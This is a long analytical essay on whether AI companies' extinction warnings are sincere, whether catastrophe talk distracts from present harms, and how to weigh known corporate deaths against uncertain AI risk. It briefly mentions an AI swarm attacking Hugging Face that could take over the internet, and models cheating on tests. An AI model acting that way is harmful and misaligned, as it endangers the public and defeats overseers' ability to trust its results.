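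In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that AI companies discourage their current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that Anthropic sometimes refuses permission. A company that wanted to spread as much fear as possible would presumably let them talk. But Hubinger's statement shows that the restriction is not complete. Most companies that care about their image also try to control who speaks for them, and a company that used fear as advertising would still want to control what its employees said.

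### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander says the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His oldest evidence about Amodei is a conversation from October 2013. MIRI (2014) lists Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, among the five people who met to discuss the institute's strategy. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, confirms that he was already thinking about "potentially world-ending AIs".

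But in many of the exchanges Amodei was the sceptic. He doubted that having parts nobody could understand would necessarily make an AI dangerous. He suggested that a large fraction of the AI systems that could end the world would first make a mistake about how the world works, and so would not threaten anyone. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make people smile and later fills the world with smiley faces, Amodei thought that would be a very strangely written AI. These views differ from the warnings he gives today. The conversation shows that Amodei took the subject seriously long before he could profit from it, which is less than Alexander claims.

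The evidence from 2017 is better. The blogger jefftk (2017) interviewed Amodei that July for *Conversation with Dario Amodei* because Amodei was both a machine learning researcher and concerned about AI risk. Amodei was then at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit with no product to sell. In a podcast the same month, quoted by Alexander, he worried about companies racing each other and hoped to make them cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley's proposal is quite close to what Amodei proposed in 2026, so Amodei didn't invent the idea to help sell Anthropic's shares.

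Altman has been less consistent. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he testified to the Senate in May 2023, the dangers he listed included privacy, disinformation and economic effects, but not extinction. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. If he was using fear to advertise, the hearing would have been an excellent place to mention extinction. A simpler explanation is that he adjusts what he says to his audience, and that frightening lawmakers is riskier than frightening newspaper readers.

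Early sincerity also doesn't rule out a subtler version of the critics' argument, that investors favor founders who believe AI could transform or destroy the world. Suppose 100 people want to start AI companies, and ten of them hold this belief. If investors prefer founders with enormous ambitions, those ten might end up running half of the successful companies. None of them would be lying, but the industry's leaders would be five times as likely to hold the belief as the original 100. Alexander's evidence about what leaders believed years ago doesn't answer this argument, which already assumes they were sincere. The views of experts whom investors didn't select are a better answer, so his survey matters more than his history of Amodei.

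### Whether the plot would be foolish

Frightening the public about AI would be a fairly sensible plan for some purposes, but if companies meant it to help them avoid regulation, it has gone badly. Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and other members of Congress have been asking Soares for advice.

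Investors have been less alarmed. Anthropic went public in November 2026, two months after Amodei agreed with Coxon, and raised about $81 billion in the largest share sale on record, according to the Associated Press. Its shares rose 17 percent on the first day. The warnings didn't ruin the sale, but this doesn't show that they helped, because Anthropic's revenue had also grown about twelvefold in a year. A better test would compare how the share prices of listed AI companies and other technology companies change in the hours after a prominent warning.

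Warnings may help companies hire people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says many candidates joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. He presents this as a way to make the whole industry safer, and it may well be. It also means a reputation for caution attracts engineers, who are extremely valuable to an AI company.

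### The laws they backed and the campaigns they paid for

The companies' political records are more informative than their statements, which are easy to make. The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required precautions from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A year later California passed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

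Anthropic's support for these laws is hard to explain as mainly an attempt to burden small rivals. SB 1047 exempted anyone who couldn't afford a $100 million model, and the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. But a large company could still gain an advantage over a medium-sized one. If following the rules cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but only about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic took in during a single quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion.

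The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes the charge of capture in defense of small companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download. It accepts that most of the people warning about AI are sincere but says they want to become permanent gatekeepers. The worry about open models is reasonable, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models would effectively ban open ones. Whether that would be capture or sensible caution depends on how dangerous the models are.

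OpenAI's record better fits a company seeking exemptions from regulation than one trying to burden its rivals. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, mainly citing competition with China. That summer, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly opposed a plan in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years.

Campaign money split along similar lines. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules, with more than $100 million. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation is imperfect evidence about OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours stronger safety rules. After the November elections, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had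 done poorly and the pro-safety groups well.

The critics' theory best fits a company that warns about AI and then fights the laws meant to control it. OpenAI has sometimes done this, so it is fair to give its warnings less weight. Anthropic has mostly supported rules that would bind it. This support is consistent with both sincerity and a milder form of regulatory capture, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company issues warnings to prevent regulation.

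### The call to slow down

In September 2026, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he fears that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes that outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI and that Musk also endorsed pacing.

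The timing of the call for a slowdown made people suspicious. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed in June to sell shares to the public. The Contrarian suggests that a slowdown would give some companies time to increase their profits before the sale, and Breakthrough Journal mentions a theory that the companies want to spend less on computers.

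A slowdown could be profitable. Suppose two AI companies each earn $100 billion a year from customers and spend $90 billion trying to get ahead of each other. If both cut that spending to $50 billion, neither gains on the other, and each makes a profit of $50 billion instead of $10 billion. If only one cuts its spending, it falls behind and loses customers. Both would therefore want an agreement to spend less, and inspectors to make sure the other kept to it.

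Amodei's motives are hard to infer from the agreement, because a company that was frightened of AI would want the same one. It gains little safety by stopping alone if its rival carries on. Even the outside evaluators don't settle the matter, since a cartel needs somebody to catch cheats. The details are better evidence of motive, because a cartel would also want to keep prices high and new competitors out, whereas a genuine safety agreement would limit dangerous new abilities and leave companies free to compete on the price of existing models.

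Anthropic's finances give the cost-cutting theory little support. Its 2 November securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Anthropic would find it hard to save that money by slowing down, because it has already promised to spend it. It could use the computers to serve customers instead of training new models, but it might then attract fewer customers than it planned.

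The proposal also led Amodei to ask for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. He writes in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Altman said the work need not wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, Associated Press reported.

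The customers have a point, since buyers may miss out on better products if companies agree to improve them more slowly. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid the problem, because competitors wouldn't have to agree on anything. Amodei moved toward this in November, when he outlined legislation with testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI. If his real aim had been a waiver, he would have had little reason to propose a law that made one less necessary.

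The other executives have so far given up very little by supporting the idea. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Alberto also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them, so a pause could preserve their lead. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal even though their companies had more to lose from a pause. They may have expected governments to refuse.

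### Whether a company that believes this should stop

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport argues that AI companies are behaving badly whether or not they believe their own warnings. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing because less careful manufacturers exist. In his view, companies that believe their warnings should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and companies that don't believe them are causing millions of people anxiety in order to enrich a few shareholders.

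The comparison overlooks Anthropic's competitors. Ford could end the harm from a dangerous truck by no longer making it, but if Anthropic stopped building AI, other companies would continue, possibly with less care. Amodei says that a careful leading company can influence the others to adopt safer practices, and that he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

This position is coherent, but it is also extremely convenient for someone who runs an AI company. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Suppose a careful company cuts the risk from each year's worth of AI progress by a fifth but makes progress 30 percent faster. The risk per calendar year is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it would have been without the company, an increase of 4 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company whose revenue depends on the answer is not the best judge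 of them.

### Companies that profit from reassurance

Critics who suspect a motive behind every warning about AI should also consider the motives of people who dismiss those warnings. Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train large AI models, and a slowdown would reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI only processes data and compared it to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. The journalist Cade Metz reports in his book *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook were putting the world in danger.

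This is much closer to what the tobacco companies did. It also suggests that the industry never agreed on a strategy of stoking fear, since two of its richest companies were working against it. Yann LeCun, who shared the field's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. His financial stake in AI doesn't make him wrong, and the same is true of Amodei's stake in Anthropic.

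### How much a motive should count

Companies and their employees differ in how likely they are to give a warning when there is no danger, just as a sincere billionaire differs from one who is only projecting. The following example uses invented numbers and again starts from a 10 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger:

| What someone hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Probability of danger afterwards |
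|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a company that profits from warnings | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| A warning from an employee who gives up a fortune to speak | 40% | 5% | 47% |
| Reassurance from a company that profits from growth | 85% | 95% | 9% |

The company's warning is very weak evidence of danger because the company would probably have given one whether or not the danger was real. The chip seller's reassurance is even weaker evidence, for the same reason. The employee's warning is much stronger evidence, but only for someone who had chosen to watch that employee beforehand. Large AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few would probably resign in protest even if there were nothing to fear. The rate of protest resignations, compared with the rate in other industries, is better evidence than one memorable case.

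A warning could even be evidence against the danger if companies with weak products were the most likely to give one. Serazio comes close to this view when he argues that the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have become more precarious. But Anthropic gave its most urgent warnings in the same quarter as its highest revenue, and its models were improving quickly. That would be unusual for a company with weak products, though it isn't decisive, because Anthropic still made an operating loss that quarter.

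A company's profit motive is a reason to trust its warnings less, but only evidence about AI itself can show whether they are true. That evidence should come from people who don't work for the companies. AI companies still control too much of it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be more convincing if they could publish their findings without his permission.

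## Whether concern about AI catastrophe draws attention from present harm

AI companies may have business reasons to prefer talk of extinction to talk of pollution, but we can't infer from their motives whether such talk makes anyone neglect present harm. The distraction hypothesis implies that present harm would get more attention if fewer people warned of catastrophe.

Suppose a newspaper plans to run 50 stories next year on harm that AI is already doing. A famous scientist then warns of extinction, and the paper runs 20 stories about that. If it ends up running only 40 stories on present harm, half of the new stories replaced stories on present harm. If the 20 stories replaced phone reviews, the paper still runs all 50. The warning might even make the editors more interested in AI, so that they run 60 stories on present harm. Outsiders don't know that the paper planned 50. If it ran 30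 such stories the year before, they will see a rise to 40 and may wrongly conclude that the warning didn't reduce coverage of present harm.

The answer could also vary by setting. A voter can easily worry about two things, but a committee with ten days for hearings has to choose, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* suggests that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from problems such as mass surveillance. El Louadi, drawing on Meredith Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, applies this distraction hypothesis to the concentration of corporate power. That version matters most for the choice between AI risk and corporate harm, but researchers have mostly tested narrower ones.

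### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't quietly change them to suit the results. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

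One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in its tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, or how large the impact would be. The extinction headlines had these effects:

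| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
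| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

P is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they would expect three or four to pass by luck alone. They therefore adjusted their P values upwards.

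The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. Most ratings of present harm also rose, though only one rose clearly. The exception was the perceived impact of present harm in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, as it would if the headlines distracted people from present harm. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, but its P value before adjustment was below 0.005, so it deserves to be taken seriously.

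But the fall did not recur in Study 3, a larger study in which each participant rated every harm instead of one chosen at random. The P value in Study 3 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely among Americans. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, which might explain part of the difference.

These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline distracts readers from present harm. They are less informative about the effect of years of coverage. Ratings also let people avoid choosing between dangers, since someone can rate two of them eight out of ten but have time to act on only one. The control group read nothing, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software.

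These harms all came from AI, so the estimates don't show whether extinction stories distract people from, say, chemical pollution. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other societal issues, which comes closer to corporate harm in general. The main article gives no estimate for that question, but the data are public, so someone could calculate one.

The participants were also members of the public rather than people who write laws or award grants. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, a more careful claim than the article's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also treats the effects on institutions' agendas and funding as open questions.

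### The argument, premise by premise

Critics rarely spell out how the distraction is supposed to happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.)

The first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does now. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is sound if both are true.

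Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than alarm about AI catastrophe, because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. This seems right, although the alarm may still have made a smaller contribution. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, probably because their companies are rich, and they would probably have as much influence if nobody had mentioned extinction. Tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and they usually played down the dangers.

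Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence on whether companies steer debate towards the future. They point out that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Google had to respond to the scandal, so its response is little evidence of what it would rather discuss. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. If the accusation is true, OpenAI was not trying to spread as much alarm as possible.

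The evidence offered for the claim about politicians comes from California. In 2024 its governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing catastrophes. Concern about catastrophe evidently did not stop the state from passing laws on present harm that year. But lawmakers had spent time on SB 1047 before the veto, and we don't know what they would otherwise have done with that time.

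Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always a fixed quantity and rules against present harm may also make catastrophe less likely. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take a similar view from the critics' side in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on who is accountable for AI. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing about a misaligned system.

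They conclude that the claims about distraction are largely unsupported. This is a fair judgement of the critics' evidence, but a weaker argument that no distraction occurs. Their reconstruction requires all four effects, whereas a critic needs only one that occurs. It also omits perhaps the most direct routes, researchers' career choices and donors' giving.

### Laws and the EU's AI Act

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk shape what governments put on their agendas, what they fund and how they regulate. Narratives could have these effects even if voters' concerns stayed the same.

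There is little sign that concern about AI catastrophe has distracted the American government from present harm. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month did emphasise existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on a global problem and leave air pollution to other meetings. Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thinks people working on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

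The most specific accusation concerns the EU. Kayser-Bril says that the European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risks did not mention societal collapse, and that its president pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months after her 2023 speech about extinction. But the Commission's main proposal to weaken the Act came more than two years after the speech, and even closer timing would be weak evidence that one caused the other. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank scornful of extinction fears, notes that extinction risk does not appear in the Act. If such fears had taken over the negotiations, the text would probably show some trace of them.

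Pressure from companies and the fear that Europe was falling behind the United States and China are also plausible reasons for weakening the Act. Either could have had the same result even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give further examples of what they see as extinction talk influencing policy. One is the Commission's choice of Yoshua Bengio in 2024 to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. His appointment shows that someone worried about extinction had influence over part of the rules, but not that his group neglected anything else. Their American examples are weaker. They say the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into the centre of policymaking, but Andreessen's firm has helped pay for a campaign against strict state rules on AI.

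Better evidence of distraction could come from drafts and minutes, which would show it directly if negotiators had dropped a rule on discrimination to make room for one on catastrophe. Researchers could also study a burst of coverage, such as the one after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. They could count legislators' questions about AI discrimination before and after it, and compare countries where the story was front-page news with countries where few people heard about it.

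An experiment would be better still. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post by a technology founder, reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A group like this could choose by lottery whom to brief first, and researchers could then check whether the briefed members said less about present harm than those not yet briefed. Until someone does this, the hypothesis will remain least tested on legislators, even though they are the group for whom it is most plausible.

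### News coverage, money and researchers' time

The public seems to have paid too little attention to AI extinction before 2026 for it to distract many people from present harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, which suggests that the public reacted quickly to a present harm. Searches are a crude measure of attention, however, and far more coverage of extinction followed in 2026.

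The effect on funding is harder to assess. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile account, says that $1.6 billion from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and donations, has gone to groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Whether this drew money away from present harm depends on where it would have gone otherwise. The movement's donors also pay for malaria nets and animal welfare, so some of the money might otherwise have gone to causes unrelated to AI or corporate harm.

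Groups that work on present harm have also kept raising money. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. Foundations often plan grants months ahead, so this grant is weak evidence about funding in later years. Swoboda and colleagues add that search interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. But ChatGPT raised interest in AI generally, so interest in AI ethics might have grown more without the concern about catastrophe.

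The critics may have a better case about researchers' time. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article about elite American universities, in which critics complained that people were obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and ignoring many others. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed who owns AI, what infrastructure it needs or how politics affects it.

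However, Bareis and colleagues deliberately selected papers that were mainly about existential risk, and most of the authors were computer scientists and engineers. Few of them would probably have studied corporate power instead. The review's search also ended in September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which treats companies and governments as central to existential risk. The gap Bareis and colleagues found is a good criticism of the earlier papers, but weak evidence that they drew anyone away from studying companies.

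### Which warnings move people to act

People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could rate every danger highly, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose among messages. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

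Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This method measures only how compelling people find each message relative to the others, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. It also doesn't measure what people do.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 the research organisation Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores seem to be relative to the most effective theme, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of participants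 signed a real petition for AI regulation. Jobs might not have come first in the American test if it had included environmental messages.

Social Change Lab had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do badly. It said in its Manifund funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk*, that it wanted to find messages AI safety campaigners could use. The blog post's own comparison is between about 300 people at a London protest over extinction and more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania. That comparison is less convincing, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest.

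The environmental result matters for corporate harm because data centres can impose external costs on their neighbours through their use of water and electricity. If people are much more willing to act on these costs than on extinction, warnings of extinction are unlikely to displace the costs from public debate. ControlAI's success suggests that parliamentarians may respond differently, though they can back safety measures without neglecting other issues.

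These findings could even mean that concern about present harm draws attention from catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners who fear catastrophe to talk about jobs and children, hoping that public pressure will lead to rules that also cover larger risks. The blog post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, helped produce a broad law that ministers and the regulator have kept extending. But a law that begins with children's chatbots may extend more easily to other chatbots than to an AI system that a company uses internally to build the next one.

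## How to compare known deaths with an uncertain catastrophe

A donor or government with a limited budget has to compare deaths that happen every year with a catastrophe that may never happen.

### The simplest comparison

The *Lancet* count of 19 million deaths a year from tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels comes to 190 million over ten years. Suppose the alternative is an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. The break-even probability for the decade is then:

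(19 million × 10) / 8.2 billion ≈ 2.3%

That is about 1 chance in 430 each year. If the annual chance of extinction from AI is higher than this, expected deaths from AI exceed those from the four industries.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even over ten years |
|---|---|
| 19 million deaths a year, and the catastrophe kills everyone | 2.3% |
| 33 million deaths a year, the higher *Lancet* total | 4.0% |
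| Only a tenth of the 19 million are due to firms' conduct | 0.23% |
| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 23% |
| Each corporate death costs 15 years of life, each catastrophe death 45 | 0.77% |
| 100 billion people who would otherwise be born also count | 0.18% |

The third row matters because many people would smoke or burn coal whatever the companies did. Nobody has measured the true share, so the tenth is only an illustration. The years of life in the fifth row are also assumptions, but a catastrophe would clearly take more years per death, since it would kill children too, while most smokers who die of smoking are well past middle age.

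The last row depends on moral philosophy. Some people think extinction would be worse than the deaths it caused because it would also prevent every later generation. Others think nobody is harmed by never being born, so for them the break-even probability stays at 2.3 percent. The number of future people is also very uncertain. If it is 100 trillion, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 500,000, and almost any suspected risk of extinction would outweigh the deaths from cigarettes. That conclusion depends much more on the assumed number of future people than on evidence about AI.

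### What the next dollar would do

Money and work should go where the next dollar or hour would prevent the most deaths, and even a perfect estimate of both death tolls would not show where that is. Heart disease kills far more people than house fires, but a town without smoke alarms should probably buy some before it pays for another cardiologist.

Suppose that $1 billion would cut corporate deaths over the next decade by 1 percent, saving 1.9 million lives. If the chance of extinction from AI is 2.3 percent and the same money would remove a hundredth of that risk, the expected number of lives saved is also 1.9 million. But AI risk might be ten times harder to reduce, so that $1 billion removes only a thousandth of it. The chance of extinction would then have to be about 23 percent for the two uses of the money to be equally good. If AI risk were a hundred times harder to reduce, the chance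 would have to be above 100 percent, which is impossible, so corporate harm should come first however likely extinction was.

Some corporate harm is easy to reduce. Economists usually estimate that a 10 percent rise in the price of cigarettes cuts smoking in rich countries by about 4 percent. If tobacco deaths worldwide eventually fell by 4 percent too, the price rise would prevent about 320,000 of the 8 million deaths a year. The full benefit would take decades, because people who have already smoked for years remain at risk. Still, a cigarette tax raises money for the government that imposes it. The main obstacle is the industry's lobbying, so a donor might do best to fund campaigners and lawyers in countries where cigarettes are cheap. Britain's levy on sugary drinks also worked, at least in reducing the amount of sugar.

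Nobody can measure success against AI catastrophe this way, because there is no yearly death toll to reduce. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as how often a model cheats on a test. Paul Christiano thinks no available fix for cheating is reliable yet (Christiano and Wiblin). The figure of ten times harder is therefore a guess that could be too high or too low.

The amount of money already spent on each problem matters too, since people usually take the best opportunities first. Techdirt puts effective altruist funding for groups concerned with existential risk from AI at $1.6 billion, excluding what AI companies themselves spend on safety. The $1.6 billion is less than 0.2 percent of the $895 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to future spending, mostly on computing. Total spending on corporate harm is harder to estimate because tax offices, pollution inspectors, courts and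 health ministries all do some of the work. It must be many times larger, though much of it goes to routine enforcement that a donor could not redirect.

Past spending could change the answer. In a simple model, the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what people have already spent on the problem. If the world has spent ten times as much on corporate harm as on AI risk, the next dollar spent on corporate harm does a tenth as much as it would if past spending were equal. This cancels out AI risk being ten times harder, so the break-even returns to 2.3 percent.

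The same model implies that society should almost never put everything into one problem. If the two problems are equally hard to reduce, the best split of money is proportional to their expected deaths. With a 4.6 percent chance of extinction, twice the break-even probability, two-thirds of the money should go to AI and one-third to corporate harm. Skills also matter, because an economist who has spent twenty years on tobacco taxes would probably waste most of any time spent on AI training methods.

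### What researchers and forecasters expect

Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent is the easiest to compare with the break-even because it concerns extinction within a decade. It is more than four times the break-even. Hubinger works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But one employee's opinion is a weak basis for spending billions, so people often turn to surveys.

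The 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2026, is the most recent large survey of AI researchers. Over half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and Alexander reports that 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the question's wording.

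*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one version of the 2023 question produced a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines presented the result as if researchers agreed there was a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

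Neither number can be compared directly with the break-even. That version of the question set no deadline, and a 5 percent chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.5 percent a decade. The question also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some people might survive. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve the term "existential risk" mainly for extinction, and surveys that used the term this way would be easier to use here.

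Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer. Christiano estimated how much this could matter in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If they were three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, a true share of 18 percent would appear in the results as:

(3 × 18) / (3 × 18 + 82) ≈ 40%

So the share of researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance could be half what the survey suggests, which would still be nearly one in five.

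How a survey asks about AI risk may matter more than whom it asks. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name their greatest worry. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11 percent. One respondent in that group was worried about how "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would use systems much stupider than a superintelligence, not about a superintelligence going rogue.

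Someone who really expected a one-in-ten chance of extinction in their lifetime would presumably worry about that more than about misinformation. Perhaps some researchers give a probability of 10 percent when surveyed but don't treat it as a prediction to act on. They may also expect the danger to come long after they are dead. The two surveys reached different people, and only about 8 percent of those invited answered O'Donovan's, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

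It is also unclear how much expertise these researchers have on this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. People who know those ideas well may have chosen to study them because they were already worried. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken. That was about three times the average among AI researchers, and it is better evidence of who attends such events than of the risk from AI.

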